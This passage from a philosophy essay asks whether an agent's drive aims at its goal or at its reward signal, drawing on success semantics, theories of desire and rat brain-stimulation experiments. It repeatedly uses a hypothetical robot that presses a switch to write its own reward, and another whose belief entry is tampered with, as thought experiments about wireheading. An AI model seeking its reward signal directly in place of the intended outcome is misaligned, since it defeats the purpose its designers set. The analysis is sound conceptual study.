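The same happens to every other entry in the record. An entry that seemed to mean that the corridor leads to food now means that it leads to a 1, and the robot has no beliefs about food. It would therefore be circular to defend the outcome reading by pointing out that the robot searches where it believes food to be. The mark on the robot's map raised the same difficulty because, according to success semantics, the mark gets its meaning from the drive it serves.

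This may seem to count against the signal reading. Someone who cares only about pleasure can presumably still believe that there is cake in the tin, and not just that opening the tin leads to pleasure. Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics might allow this. As González de Prado Salas (2018) explains in *Still Unsuccessful*, Blackburn holds that part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. The robot typically gets its 1 because there is food in the box, so B could be about food even though the drive is for the 1.

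A second drive would strengthen the case. Suppose the robot also has a drive to keep mice away, with its own sensor and register, and B makes it shut the left-hand box whenever this drive is on. Opening and shutting the box now succeed through different sensors, but food in the box helps explain both successes. González de Prado Salas doubts, however, that we can decide in a principled way what belongs in such an explanation. A full account of why the robot gets a 1 would include the sensor and the wiring as well as the food, and which of these we mention depends on our interests. Even if Blackburn is right, his proposal doesn't support the outcome reading, because the robot would have beliefs about food while wanting something else, as the pleasure-seeker does with cake.

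### Actions that fail through ignorance

The best-known objections to Whyte's theory concern the claim that true beliefs guarantee success. Blackburn points out that an agent's other false beliefs can make an action based on a true one fail. Whyte tries to avoid this by starting with whole sets of beliefs. Robert Brandom's more serious objection is that an action can fail even if all the beliefs behind it are true. In Nanay's example, someone knows that the cookies are in the cupboard and where the cupboard is, but has no idea that its door is locked.

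Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this "no-impediment" belief is false when the door is locked. Nanay poses a dilemma. If a no-impediment belief is one we need to be motivated to act, then all we need is to have no belief that there is an obstacle, or to think that the action has a chance of working, and neither guarantees success. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

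González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, because we can learn something about a belief by comparing the different actions it leads to. His own objection is that the comparison may never end. Take the belief that the water in a pot is boiling. Cooking pasta in it fails if the pasta is rotten, while using it to set a thermometer to 100°C fails if the water is too salty. Comparing the two actions removes both conditions from the belief's content, but very low air pressure would spoil both actions. However many actions we compare, some shared obstacle may remain. He expects the problem to be worst for agents that can do few things with a belief, such as young children and animals.

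The register agent is an extreme case because it has a single drive and uses B only to open the box. We therefore cannot tell whether B means "there is food in the box" or "there is food in the box and the lid is not jammed". Even on the outcome reading, the most we can attribute to the agent is something like "opening the box yields food". But this gives us no reason to prefer either reading of the drive, since the signal reading gives B a meaning of the same form.

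Brandom's objection bears on wireheading in one way, because what counts as an obstacle depends on what the agent wants. A dead sensor is an obstacle to getting a 1, but not to getting food. If the robot has a no-impediment belief, a dead sensor makes that belief false on the signal reading but leaves it true on the outcome reading. So we cannot use the robot's unforeseen failures to find out what its drive is for, because we must already know that to recognise them as failures.

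Nanay restricts success semantics to the states that guide an action from moment to moment, rather than applying it to all beliefs. To pick up an apple, one must represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy. Getting these right makes success more likely whatever else one believes, but doesn't guarantee it, because the apple might explode. This avoids the locked cupboard problem, but such states leave out much of what an agent wants. Nanay accepts that if Judy slaps Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant, the state that guides her hand represents where a face is but not whose it is. Likewise, the state that guides the robot's arm represents where the lid is and how far to lift it. These are the same whether the robot wants food or a 1.

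## Imitation cherries and desires defined by what satisfies them

Whyte uses basic desires to escape the circle between beliefs and desires. In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), he adds a learning condition to Russell's idea that a desire is for what ends it. On his account, a basic desire is for whatever would both quench it and reinforce the behaviour that led to the quenching. Quenching that also reinforces this behaviour is called reinforcing satisfaction.

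Chandler states the idea formally. A state of affairs G is the content of a desire D if and only if

1. D causes an action A, A causes G, and G causes D to end; and
2. the ending of D raises the probability that D will cause A in the future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. Getting the chocolate ends the desire and makes a trip to the fridge more likely the next time the desire occurs, so the desire was for chocolate. Whyte meant these two conditions counterfactually, as Shojaeenejad explains. The desire is for chocolate if chocolate *would* end it and *would* reinforce whatever led to the chocolate, even if the person never gets any. Taken literally, the conditions would give no content to a desire that is never fulfilled.

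### What the reinforcement clause excludes

A punch in the stomach ends a hungry man's appetite but does not make him look for another punch when he is next hungry, so the second clause excludes it. The clause also excludes the orchard case that Baumann's repair could not handle, since the owner's punch does not make the man more likely to climb in again. Chandler's example is a glass of sour milk, which can end a desire for food without encouraging anyone to drink sour milk again.

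The reinforced behaviour has to serve the same desire. Shojaeenejad imagines someone who gets hungry at midnight, watches a disgusting video and loses their appetite. They may well watch such a video the next time, because they also want to stop craving food at night. The video then reinforces behaviour that serves this second desire, so it would be wrong to conclude that the hunger was for a video. To apply the theory here, we must be able to tell which desire caused the person to press play, without relying on what either desire is for.

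The clause excludes neither the pear nor the robot's switch. A man who makes do with a pear is more likely to go to the fruit bowl again. The 1 that turns off the register agent's drive is also the reward the robot learns from, so pressing the switch quenches the drive and makes the next press more likely.

### Dretske's theory of desire

Fred Dretske had proposed a similar account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show how reasons can explain what we do even though nerve signals cause all our movements, and he answered that reasons and nerve signals explain different things. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a friend's house where a thermostat opens the garage door on hot days. The heat explains why the door opened just now. But the thermostat may control the garage door and not the furnace because the friend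 found that opening the door cools the house.

Dretske used learning to answer this second kind of question about animals. Suppose that pressing a lever brings a rat food only when a light is on. Some state inside the rat indicates that the light is on, and after training this state causes the rat to press, because pressing when the light was on produced food. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) describes a pure desire for a stimulus R, on this theory, as the tendency to build such a link between an internal state and a movement when the movement results in R. Lockery and Stich think that Dretske's account of belief suits animal learning better than human thought.

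Dretske's theory of desire depends on what has reinforced an agent's behaviour, whereas Whyte's depends on what would reinforce it, so the two differ over an agent with no past. Ludwig points out that we would still explain a man's actions by his reasons if we were convinced that he had come into existence five minutes ago. Shojaeenejad makes a similar point about Swampman, an imaginary being who appears fully formed by chance and has never learned anything. On Whyte's theory, Swampman can want to sit if sitting down would quench one of his desires and reinforce sitting down. Shojaeenejad adds that Dretske himself seems to need counterfactual reinforcement to settle exactly what a learner desires.

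An agent that has stopped learning raises the opposite problem. Once engineers freeze the register agent's policy, nothing would reinforce its behaviour. The drive therefore fails Whyte's second clause and is not a basic desire for anything, though the robot still moves about and searches as before. On Dretske's theory, the drive could keep the content it acquired in training.

That content would still have to be food or a 1 in the register, and both occurred in training. Dretske's theory seems to favour the 1, because the robot tends to strengthen whatever led to a 1, with or without food. Ludwig, arguing that Dretske cannot explain how beliefs come to play their part in behaviour, objects that such a tendency is sensitive only to proximal stimuli, meaning those that reach the system directly. These stimuli reinforce behaviour independently of the distant events that the system's states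 indicate. In the robot, this sensitivity to proximal stimuli supports the signal reading, since the register can affect learning directly and food cannot.

Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. A creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way. On Schroeder's theory, the robot's drive is for food if the 1 in the register represents food. We then need a separate theory of what the 1 represents before we can say what the robot wants.

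### Two cases with cherries

Whyte thought that his account, as it stood, gave neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for a desire to have a given content. In one example, a woman wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire is fulfilled, but she doesn't know it, so she goes on wanting cherries and becomes no more likely to repeat anything she did. An outcome can therefore fulfil a desire without quenching it or reinforcing any behaviour.

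In the second case, she wants to eat real cherries, which she believes are healthier than imitation ones, but she cannot tell them apart by taste. A stallholder sells her imitation cherries as real. She eats them, her desire goes away, and she returns to the stall the next time she wants cherries. The imitation cherries quenched her desire and reinforced the trip to the stall, but they did not fulfil the desire, just as the cheese did not fulfil Annie's desire for ham. Whyte's unamended account implies that they did fulfil it, and that she wanted either real or imitation cherries.

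Her contentment doesn't show that she wanted what she ate, because it depended on a mistake. If she learned how the stallholder had cheated her, she would presumably stop going there. Whyte's amendment is meant to exclude satisfaction that depends on mistakes.

### Normal conditions and better perception

Whyte's amendment is that a basic desire is for whatever would reinforcingly satisfy it *under normal conditions*. He saw that defining normal conditions as those in which satisfaction and fulfilment coincide would be circular, because he was using satisfaction to explain fulfilment. He also could not define them as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be usual. If every stall in town sold imitation cherries, the woman would still want real ones. The same problem arose with the robot once its presses of the switch outnumbered its training trials.

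Whyte instead defined normal conditions by the agent's perception. A desire D is for O if O would quench D and reinforce the behaviour that led to O, and would still do both however much the agent's perception improved. A woman with a sharper palate would notice the imitation cherries, and they would no longer satisfy her. Real cherries still would, so her desire is for real cherries.

This wording does not easily cover the cherries in the handbag. They do not satisfy the woman now, so their satisfying her cannot "remain" true as her perception improves. Whyte needs to say that O must satisfy her at some level of perception and at every higher level. Her desire would stop if her perception were sharp enough for her to notice the cherries in her bag.

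Shojaeenejad describes a case that better perception would not solve. Someone who wants to eat cherries is paralysed, and an outside force pushes cherries into his mouth and works his jaws and throat. He has eaten cherries and no longer wants them, but he did nothing, so there is no behaviour to reinforce. Shojaeenejad weakens the second clause, so that what fulfils a desire need only *tend* to reinforce any act that brings it about. If the man had arranged the feeding himself, he would be more likely to arrange it again.

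### The charge of circularity

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that Whyte's definition of normal conditions is circular, because we cannot decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming what that person wants. Shojaeenejad thinks this is not so obvious. An agent's perception could improve simply by distinguishing more states of the world, and we could judge this without knowing anything about the agent's desires.

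This defence is only partial, because it counts every new power of discrimination as an improvement, and most have nothing to do with cherries. If the woman could tell microscopic events apart, no two cherries would seem the same to her, and how she would then react to a cherry has no bearing on what she wants when she walks up to the stall. The relevant improvement is the ability to distinguish real cherries from imitations, but we pick it out because we already know that she wants real cherries.

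Sharper perception might also change what she wants. Suppose cherries with a wide range of acidity would now fulfil her desire, but a finer palate would make her fussy, so that only cherries in a narrow range would satisfy her. Whyte's test then implies, falsely, that she already wants only cherries in that range. We would like to say that better perception changes her desire in this case, whereas with the imitation cherries it reveals what she already wanted. But in both cases, something that used to satisfy her no longer does, and Whyte could tell the cases apart only by assuming what her desire was for.

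A defender might consider what the woman would do if she had more information but the same palate. She would stop buying from the stall if she learned that it sells imitations, whereas learning the exact acidity of a cherry would make no difference. This test separates the two cases well. However, it relies on what she would do if she had certain beliefs, and the content of a basic desire was not supposed to depend on the contents of beliefs.

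### Desires for one's own sensations

Shojaeenejad concludes that Whyte chose the wrong examples. Whether cherries quench the woman's desire depends on whether she believes she has them, so the desire is not basic. Better examples are the motives involved in itches, hunger, thirst, and pleasant or painful sensations. Shojaeenejad calls these immediate desires, which become sensory inclinations in a later version of the theory. Their objects are internal states of the agent, such as tasting something cherry-like.

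A sensory inclination is for an internal state E if E would quench the inclination and tend to reinforce whatever led to E. This is Whyte's original account, restricted to a smaller class of motives and with no mention of normal conditions. The imitation cherries are no longer a counterexample, because they taste just like real ones and so satisfy an inclination towards that taste. The handbag case does not arise, because having cherries in a bag is not an internal state.

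The agent also needs no beliefs about what she is getting. An infant may like a cherry-like taste, and become more likely to repeat whatever produced it, without any idea that this is what she likes. An adult might be willing to bet that a certain action won't produce the taste, but if it does, Shojaeenejad thinks she will still be more inclined to repeat it. She may even believe that she craves only real cherries, and discover that she was wrong when imitations satisfy the craving just as well, much as Russell's traveller learned that he wanted revenge.

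According to Shojaeenejad, nothing could satisfy a desire defined by what satisfies it without fulfilling it. In one example, which comes close to wireheading, direct brain stimulation gives a person the experience of a cherry-like taste. This fulfils the desire for the taste, although there are no cherries and the person did nothing. If pressing a button caused the stimulation, the stimulation would reinforce pressing it. So for the most basic desires in this theory, the signal reading is correct, and a person who gets the sensation by stimulation has not made a mistake.

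The claim that satisfaction and fulfilment must occur together is too strong, at least for machines. Shojaeenejad allows that an immediate desire can be for any state of the agent that its own mechanisms can detect directly, even if that state is not a conscious experience. A 1 in the register seems to qualify. The register is closer to the drive than the food is, but if someone cuts the connection between the register and the circuit that turns the drive off, the register can hold a 1 while the drive stays on. The desire is then fulfilled but not satisfied, just as it was when food arrived and the sensor was dead.

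The problem of where to stop in the causal chain also arises here. The taste of cherries may cause a feeling of pleasure, and a later event in the brain may end the craving. The definition does not determine which of these the inclination is for.

### From sensations to things in the world

A theory that covered only desires for sensations would leave out most of what people want. Shojaeenejad accounts for the rest with levels built on immediate desires. On the first level, a belief that the juice in the fridge has a cherry-like taste leads someone who desires that taste to open the fridge and drink. The belief is about the condition that makes such actions more likely to fulfil the desires they serve. This condition concerns the juice, so the belief can be false.

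First-level beliefs then give content to a second level of desires. A desire on this level is for whatever the actions it causes would tend to bring about if the first-level beliefs behind them were true. For example, someone who wants there to be a bottle of cherry-tasting juice in the fridge may buy one because the label looks right. If the juice tastes nothing like cherries, the desire is unfulfilled, even if the buyer never opens the bottle and stops wanting juice. The account therefore allows for the kind of error that Whyte introduced normal conditions to explain. Second-level desires help give content to further beliefs, such as the belief that a certain supermarket stocks the brand, and these make further desires possible. The account isn't circular, because the desires on each level depend only on beliefs from lower levels.

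The lower levels still do not distinguish real cherries from imitations that seem exactly the same. First-level beliefs are about how things will look, taste and feel, and what will happen to the agent if she acts in a certain way. If her brain were kept alive in a vat and connected to a program that responded to her attempted movements with the same sensations as before, the program would make those beliefs true or false.

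To care whether the cherries are real, she would need more complex representations or motives. In the later version of the theory, these might concern what causes what, and whether several of her experiences have similar causes. But the theory does not fully explain how an agent comes to care about a difference she cannot perceive. The woman at the stall cared about such a difference, so the case that prompted Whyte's amendment still lacks a full explanation.

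### A drive that a belief turns off

The woman at the stall stops wanting cherries because she believes she has eaten some, while the register agent's drive stops because a register holds a 1. We can compare these two kinds of quenching using an imagined second robot, whose drive turns off when it believes food has come. The robot forms this belief from a camera and a sensor in the tray, stores it as an entry in its record, and deletes the entry if later evidence counts against it. The entry is also the robot's reward, so the robot learns to repeat whatever led to it.

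Suppose someone puts plastic food in the tray, and the second robot's camera is too poor to tell the difference. The entry appears and the drive goes off. On Whyte's first account, the plastic fulfilled the drive, because it turned the drive off and reinforced what the robot had done. With a better camera, the robot would see that the food was plastic and keep searching, whereas real food would still turn the drive off. Whyte's amendment therefore supports the outcome reading for this robot, on which the drive was for food and the robot mistook the plastic for it.

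The same amendment doesn't help with the register agent. Even if a perfect camera lets the robot see that the tray is empty when it presses the switch, the register still reads 1, the drive still stops, and the robot is still more likely to press the switch next time. Food would also satisfy the drive as long as the sensor works, so one could read Whyte's test as supporting the either-or reading instead of the signal reading. On both readings, the robot gets what it wanted when it presses the switch.

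A defender of the outcome reading could say that the register is one of the robot's senses, so a 1 means that food has arrived, and a robot with better perception would not get a false 1. But after the switch writes a 1, the register does hold a 1, so it is accurate as a record of its own state. The 1 is false only if the register's function is to signal food. If it has that function because the engineers built it for that purpose, then their purpose, not reinforcing satisfaction, would determine what the robot wants. If it has that function because the robot wants food, we have assumed the answer, as Hattiangadi complained.

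| What happens | Reinforcing satisfaction alone | With normal conditions | With sensory inclinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register agent presses the switch | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The second robot takes plastic food for real | Fulfilled | Not fulfilled | Depends on what gives the belief its content |
| Real food arrives and the second robot does not notice | Not fulfilled | Fulfilled | Depends on what gives the belief its content |

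The defence of the second robot's outcome reading does not cover a case where another switch writes "food has come" directly into the robot's record and prevents the robot from deleting it. No improvement to the camera would bring the drive back, so tampering with the belief passes Whyte's test. A defender could say that an entry no evidence can remove is not really a belief. This seems reasonable, but it makes the outcome reading depend on how the robot updates its record as well as on how well it sees.

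On the third account, it is unclear whether the second robot's drive is for food. The entry is an internal state that quenches the drive and reinforces what led to it, so by the definition of a sensory inclination, the drive might be for the entry itself. The same reasoning would imply that the woman at the stall only wanted to *believe* that she was eating real cherries. Shojaeenejad excludes such cases by requiring that an immediate desire be satisfied by what actually fulfils it, not by what the agent thinks fulfils it. This condition mentions what the agent thinks, but Shojaeenejad argues that this is harmless because we can define the simplest desires and the simplest beliefs together by their roles. In a robot with only one drive, however, nothing yet makes the entry a belief about food, so the condition has nothing to exclude.

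A second drive can supply what is missing. Suppose the robot burns food for power, and another drive turns off when the robot's battery is full. This second drive is a sensory inclination for a full battery. When it is on and the record contains the entry "food has come", the robot loads whatever is in the tray into its burner. This succeeds only if the tray holds something that will charge the battery, so that is what the entry now means. Entries about the boxes get their content in the same way. If they are true when the first drive makes the robot open a box, the tray will then hold something that can charge the battery. The first drive is therefore a drive for something that can charge the battery, and a pellet that does not burn does not fulfil it, even if the camera registers it as food.

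So the robot's first drive is for something outside the robot, even though the theory starts from an internal state. But anything that charged the battery as well as food does would also fulfil this drive. The second drive is still for a full battery, however it became full.

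## Rats that press a lever to stimulate their own brains

Step (2) of the argument for the signal reading is that the reward signal quenches a drive as fully as the outcome does. This is true of the register agent by design but may be false of real animals. The obvious place to check is the experiments that gave wireheading its name, in which rats pressed a lever to send an electric current into their own brains.

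James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Olds was learning to implant electrodes in the midbrain, and the electrode in his first rat ended up much too far forward. He put the rat on a table top and switched on the current whenever it was in a particular spot. The rat kept going back there, and when he chose a different spot, it came to prefer that one. Milner then built a box with a lever that let rats deliver the current themselves, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the results.

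According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each lever press sent a brief pulse to an electrode in the rat's brain for three hours, and for a further 30 minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner scored the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once, which measures how steadily it pressed but not how fast. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods while the current was on. Olds and Milner thought this stimulation might control behaviour more than any other reward that experimenters had used with animals.

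### Pressing rates and the sites that worked

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Each pulse lasted at most half a second, so a rat had to release the pedal and press again to get another. With no current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay where they stood to look out of the box, and at most about five times an hour after that. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. In an early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats worked for the current at 36 and avoided it at 11, and it made no difference at the other 29.

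| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Part of the midbrain tegmentum | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, further forward | About 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

Olds wondered whether the small box was only encouraging a compulsion, so he tested the rats in a maze with a pedal at the end. One group of hungry rats ran for food and another ran for current. The group that ran for current learned almost as quickly and eventually ran as fast. Its first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days. On those later days the rats had received no current since the day before, so they did not need a fresh pulse to start running.

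In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more pulses at a second lever. The shock to its feet grew stronger with each crossing. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for the stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

### Whether the current quiets anything

These results leave little doubt that the current reinforces pressing. Whether it also reduces a drive is a separate question, though many psychologists of the time would not have distinguished the two. According to the drive-reduction theory, which then dominated psychology, hunger and thirst are unpleasant states that push an animal to act, and a reward is only a reduction in such a state. By this account, a rewarding current should make the rat less active.

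Some rats did slow down. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control eating and drinking, kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. The septal rats had pressed less than this, so tiredness probably doesn't explain why they slowed down.

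Rats may also prefer a certain strength of current. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers, one of which raised the current slightly with each pulse while the other lowered it. By switching levers now and then, two rats kept the current within narrow bounds over sessions of four and six hours. They kept pressing after reaching the preferred level, so they were only a little like an animal seeking the right amount of food. Olds's work suggests another explanation for the upper limit, since a stronger current spreads further and at some sites reaches neighbouring cells whose stimulation the rat avoids.

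For step (2), it matters whether the current reduces an ordinary drive such as hunger. At many sites it seems to increase the drive instead. Olds found that hunger made rats press more when the electrode was in certain parts of the posterior hypothalamus. The current also made rats eat more when delivered about 1.5 millimetres from the midline, where they usually stimulated themselves at extremely high rates. Closer to the midline, the current sometimes reduced eating, and rats pressed much more slowly. According to *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when the current was on also pressed at a high rate to get it.

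Olds saw that a defender of drive reduction could explain these results. The current might relieve some conflicting drive and so free the rat to eat, or it might reach separate cells for hunger and for reward. But the first explanation requires a hidden drive for which there is no independent evidence, and the second implies that a pulse of current can be rewarding while hunger grows.

A more recent experiment with mice comes closer to separating the two. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, the experimenters used light to activate cells that make mice eat. Mice that had learned to press for this stimulation with food present kept pressing when the food was gone. Mice that trained without food hardly pressed. So animals will sometimes work to activate these cells, but here the value of doing so depended on a history of eating.

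Other experiments made rats choose between food and stimulation. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how deprived rats pressed for food when rewarding stimulation was also available. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites a series of studies in which rats chose stimulation over food even when this led to starvation. In its own experiment, rats received continuous stimulation of the same pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still on. The experimenters controlled the current, so the result doesn't show that a rat with its own lever would eat. It does suggest that the earlier rats starved because they chose stimulation, not because the current removed their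 need or ability to eat.

If every pulse quenched a desire for that pulse and a new desire followed at once, then almost any event that an animal repeats would count as quenching something. We can observe quenching in the septal rats, but we don't see it in the hypothalamic rats.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* presents a modern successor to the drive-reduction theory, in which reward depends on how much an outcome reduces the body's deviation from its ideal state. Through learning, the cues and actions that precede this reward become rewarding too, which explains why money or a light that predicts food can motivate. A defender of the theory might add that the electrode imitates the reward that a fall in drive would normally produce. If so, the signal reinforces pressing although no drive has fallen, and step (2) is false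 of such a rat.

### Two verdicts on the same rat

Russell and Whyte disagree about the rat that pressed for 26 hours and then slept. Its pressing tended to cause exhaustion, continued until the rat was exhausted, and was followed by rest. By Russell's definition, exhaustion was therefore the purpose of the pressing, which is hard to believe. Russell could say that a separate cycle aimed at sleep interrupted the pressing, but then the pressing never reached an end of its own, and we cannot use his theory to determine its purpose.

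He could instead say that the rat was enjoying itself, since the current stimulated only movement that tended to prolong the current. This may fit a rat at the lever, but it doesn't fit a rat in the maze, which hurried towards the pedal before it had received any current that day.

On Whyte's account, the rat has a basic desire only for something that both reinforces the pressing and ends it. The current reinforces the pressing but does not end it. The rat stops when it is exhausted, but exhaustion presumably does not reinforce the pressing, so the rat has no basic desire for either. Dretske's theory depends on reinforcement alone, so it implies that the rat wants the current.

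The septal rat is an easier case for Russell, Whyte and Dretske. The current eventually quiets it, and it returns to the lever another day, so all three can agree that it wanted the current. This is the closest these experiments come to the register agent. But the current quieted an urge to press that the experimenters had created, which doesn't show that it could replace food for a hungry rat.

### Reports from people

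A person can tell us what the current feels like, but the human evidence is weaker than the evidence from rats. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment published in 1963 by Bishop and colleagues, who worked under Robert Heath at Tulane University. They implanted electrodes in eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man and gave him a lever and a button that switched the electrodes on. They classed the electrodes as rewarding or aversive, and changed the connections and the strength of the current as the experiment went on. One man's behaviour cannot show what is typical, and he may have been trying to please the doctors who had operated on him and were watching.

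Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, writes that such electrodes gave psychiatric patients sudden urges to have sex or to drink, and that the patients pressed buttons to stimulate themselves. He suspects that the electrodes gave them little pleasure. People's accounts of such experiences are uncertain evidence either way because, as Berridge notes, people sometimes construct false explanations for their choices.

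A study of drug users avoids some of this difficulty by comparing what people said with what they did. In the study, described in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The dose reinforced their choice even though they reported no pleasure or other effect from it.

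### Wanting and liking

Berridge explains such cases by distinguishing two processes that usually occur together. "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward or a cue that predicts it, unlike wanting in the ordinary sense, which depends on what a person remembers and expects. "Liking" is the pleasure of receiving the reward. Berridge claims that "wanting" depends on the brain chemical dopamine and "liking" does not.

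Researchers measure "liking" mainly by facial reactions. Human infants, apes and rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but they reacted normally when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, and they could still learn to dislike it. Rats whose dopamine systems were stimulated worked harder for food but did not seem to enjoy it more.

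Evidence from people also suggests that wanting can be separate from liking. Parkinson's patients with depleted dopamine give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. When patients take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, 15 per cent or more develop compulsive gambling, shopping or similar habits, but they don't seem to enjoy these activities more than before. Facial reactions do not directly show how a pulse of current feels, so the claim that rats "want" the current without "liking" it much is an inference from these other cases.

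A satisfaction theory cannot count a rise in "wanting" as satisfaction, because "wanting" is part of what moves the animal, and increasing it leaves the animal further from rest. The smell of food, for example, can increase a hungry animal's urge to eat without satisfying it.

"Liking" is a better candidate, because it is a response to getting something. But the rats without dopamine liked the sweet solution and had no urge to get it, so liking something cannot be enough to satisfy a desire for it, since there may be no desire to satisfy. Drugs can also produce "liking". Berridge found small areas of the rat brain, each about a cubic millimetre, where injections of certain drugs doubled or tripled the facial reactions to a pleasant taste. If liking fixed what a desire is for, a drug that produced enough of it would fulfil a desire for food in an animal that had no food. The argument for the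 signal reading could then be repeated with these areas in place of the register.

### The reward theory of desire

Schroeder's theory of desire, which he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, offers a different way to resist that argument. On this theory, desires use representations to drive learning from reward. The theory concerns what an animal desires for its own sake, and a reward is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning. According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024), the brain's reward system uses representations of the animal's surroundings to compute how much reward the animal is receiving now and how much it can expect next. Any mismatch with what the system had predicted produces a learning signal. To desire food is to have a system arranged so that a representation of food would contribute to the signal if it occurred. An animal can therefore have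 a desire while it is asleep, and Schroeder compares the desire to a light bulb that a switch can turn on.

The theory has the attractive result that the electrode can reinforce lever pressing without fulfilling a desire, whether or not the current quiets a drive. Normally, food leads the rat to represent food, and this representation leads to the learning signal. The current produces the signal directly. The rat learns to press because its learning system is working as usual, but no desire has been fulfilled because the rat has not represented anything as having come about. A hungry rat that presses until it starves wanted food all along and never got it.

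This reply works only if the electrode bypasses every representation, and after a few presses that is no longer clearly true. The rat soon learns to recognise the pedal and, in the maze, the way to it. Its representation of the pedal may now contribute to the signal, so that the rat wants to press the pedal for its own sake.

Pober's critique of the theory makes this problem more pressing. He discusses an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the correct lever when a light blinked. At first the monkeys' dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. Later they fired at the light, and the juice no longer changed their firing because the monkeys fully expected it. A theory based on reinforcement alone might have to conclude that the monkeys had come to want the light. Pober argues that desires are tied to expected reward, not to received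 reward as Arpaly and Schroeder think. His reason is that a desire has to cause action before the animal gets what it wants, and the reward system registers received reward only afterwards.

Pober supports this with two examples. Marge expects to hate frog legs but loves them when she tries them, and Homer looks forward to a chocolate bar that turns out to be too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the chocolate bar. Pober thinks both results are wrong, though he admits that they don't refute the theory. Its defenders can say that Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do.

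Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the alternative because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a belief that it will be sunny tomorrow and a desire for sun can have the same content but call for different responses. If it rains, one should revise the belief, but one should change the weather, if one could, to satisfy the desire.

The argument from timing is not decisive. Received reward could shape the system's expectations over many trials, and these expectations could then cause the action, so the desire would still cause it indirectly. A defender of the original theory could also deny Pober's assumption that the momentary desire that moves someone must be the activation of the lasting one.

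Whether the electrode fulfils one of the rat's desires depends partly on which of the two versions we accept. On Pober's version, an animal desires whatever its learned cues lead its reward system to expect, provided that the animal represents the thing expected. The rat in the maze responds to such cues. If it also represents the pulse, perhaps as a feeling, then it desires the pulse, and the electrode fulfils that desire. The signal reading would then be right about this desire.

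### Tampering with a representation

Even on the first press, the current might work at some sites by producing a false representation of food, rather than by bypassing representation. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that some cells in the hypothalamus that respond to rewarding stimulation also respond when a hungry monkey receives food. Olds had already inferred from the effects of hunger and sex hormones that different reward sites serve different drives.

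The reward theory can also accommodate this. If the cells represent food, the current makes the rat represent food that is not there, and its desire for food is unfulfilled, like the desire of the woman who bought imitation cherries. The false representation still produces the learning signal, so the rat learns to press the lever.

Tomasik (2014), in an essay he calls speculative, points out that an agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs could similarly get rewards by changing those beliefs. People cannot do this at will. Someone running from a predator cannot decide to believe he is relaxing on a beach. But they can do it indirectly, for example by joining a cult because they expect it to persuade them of something comforting. On the reward theory, the comfort reinforces joining the cult, and the desire is fulfilled only if the comforting belief is true.

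This assumes we know what the representations are about. If the cells in the hypothalamus represent food, the rat desires food, and the current makes the cells represent food that isn't there. If they represent the taste of food, the rat desires a taste. If they represent only that a reward has arrived, the current makes that representation true. The same question arises for the 1 in the robot's register. Tan's undergraduate thesis, *Can Machines Have Desires?* (2019), argues that on the reward theory some machine-learning systems could have desires if they have the necessary representations, but this does not settle what any particular signal represents.

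The reward theory explains desire in terms of representation, so it needs an account of representation that does not depend on desire, such as one based on what a representation was selected to track. Success semantics does depend on desire, so combining it with the reward theory would bring back the circularity that basic desires were meant to remove.

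## Saccharin and the outcome that a drive was selected for

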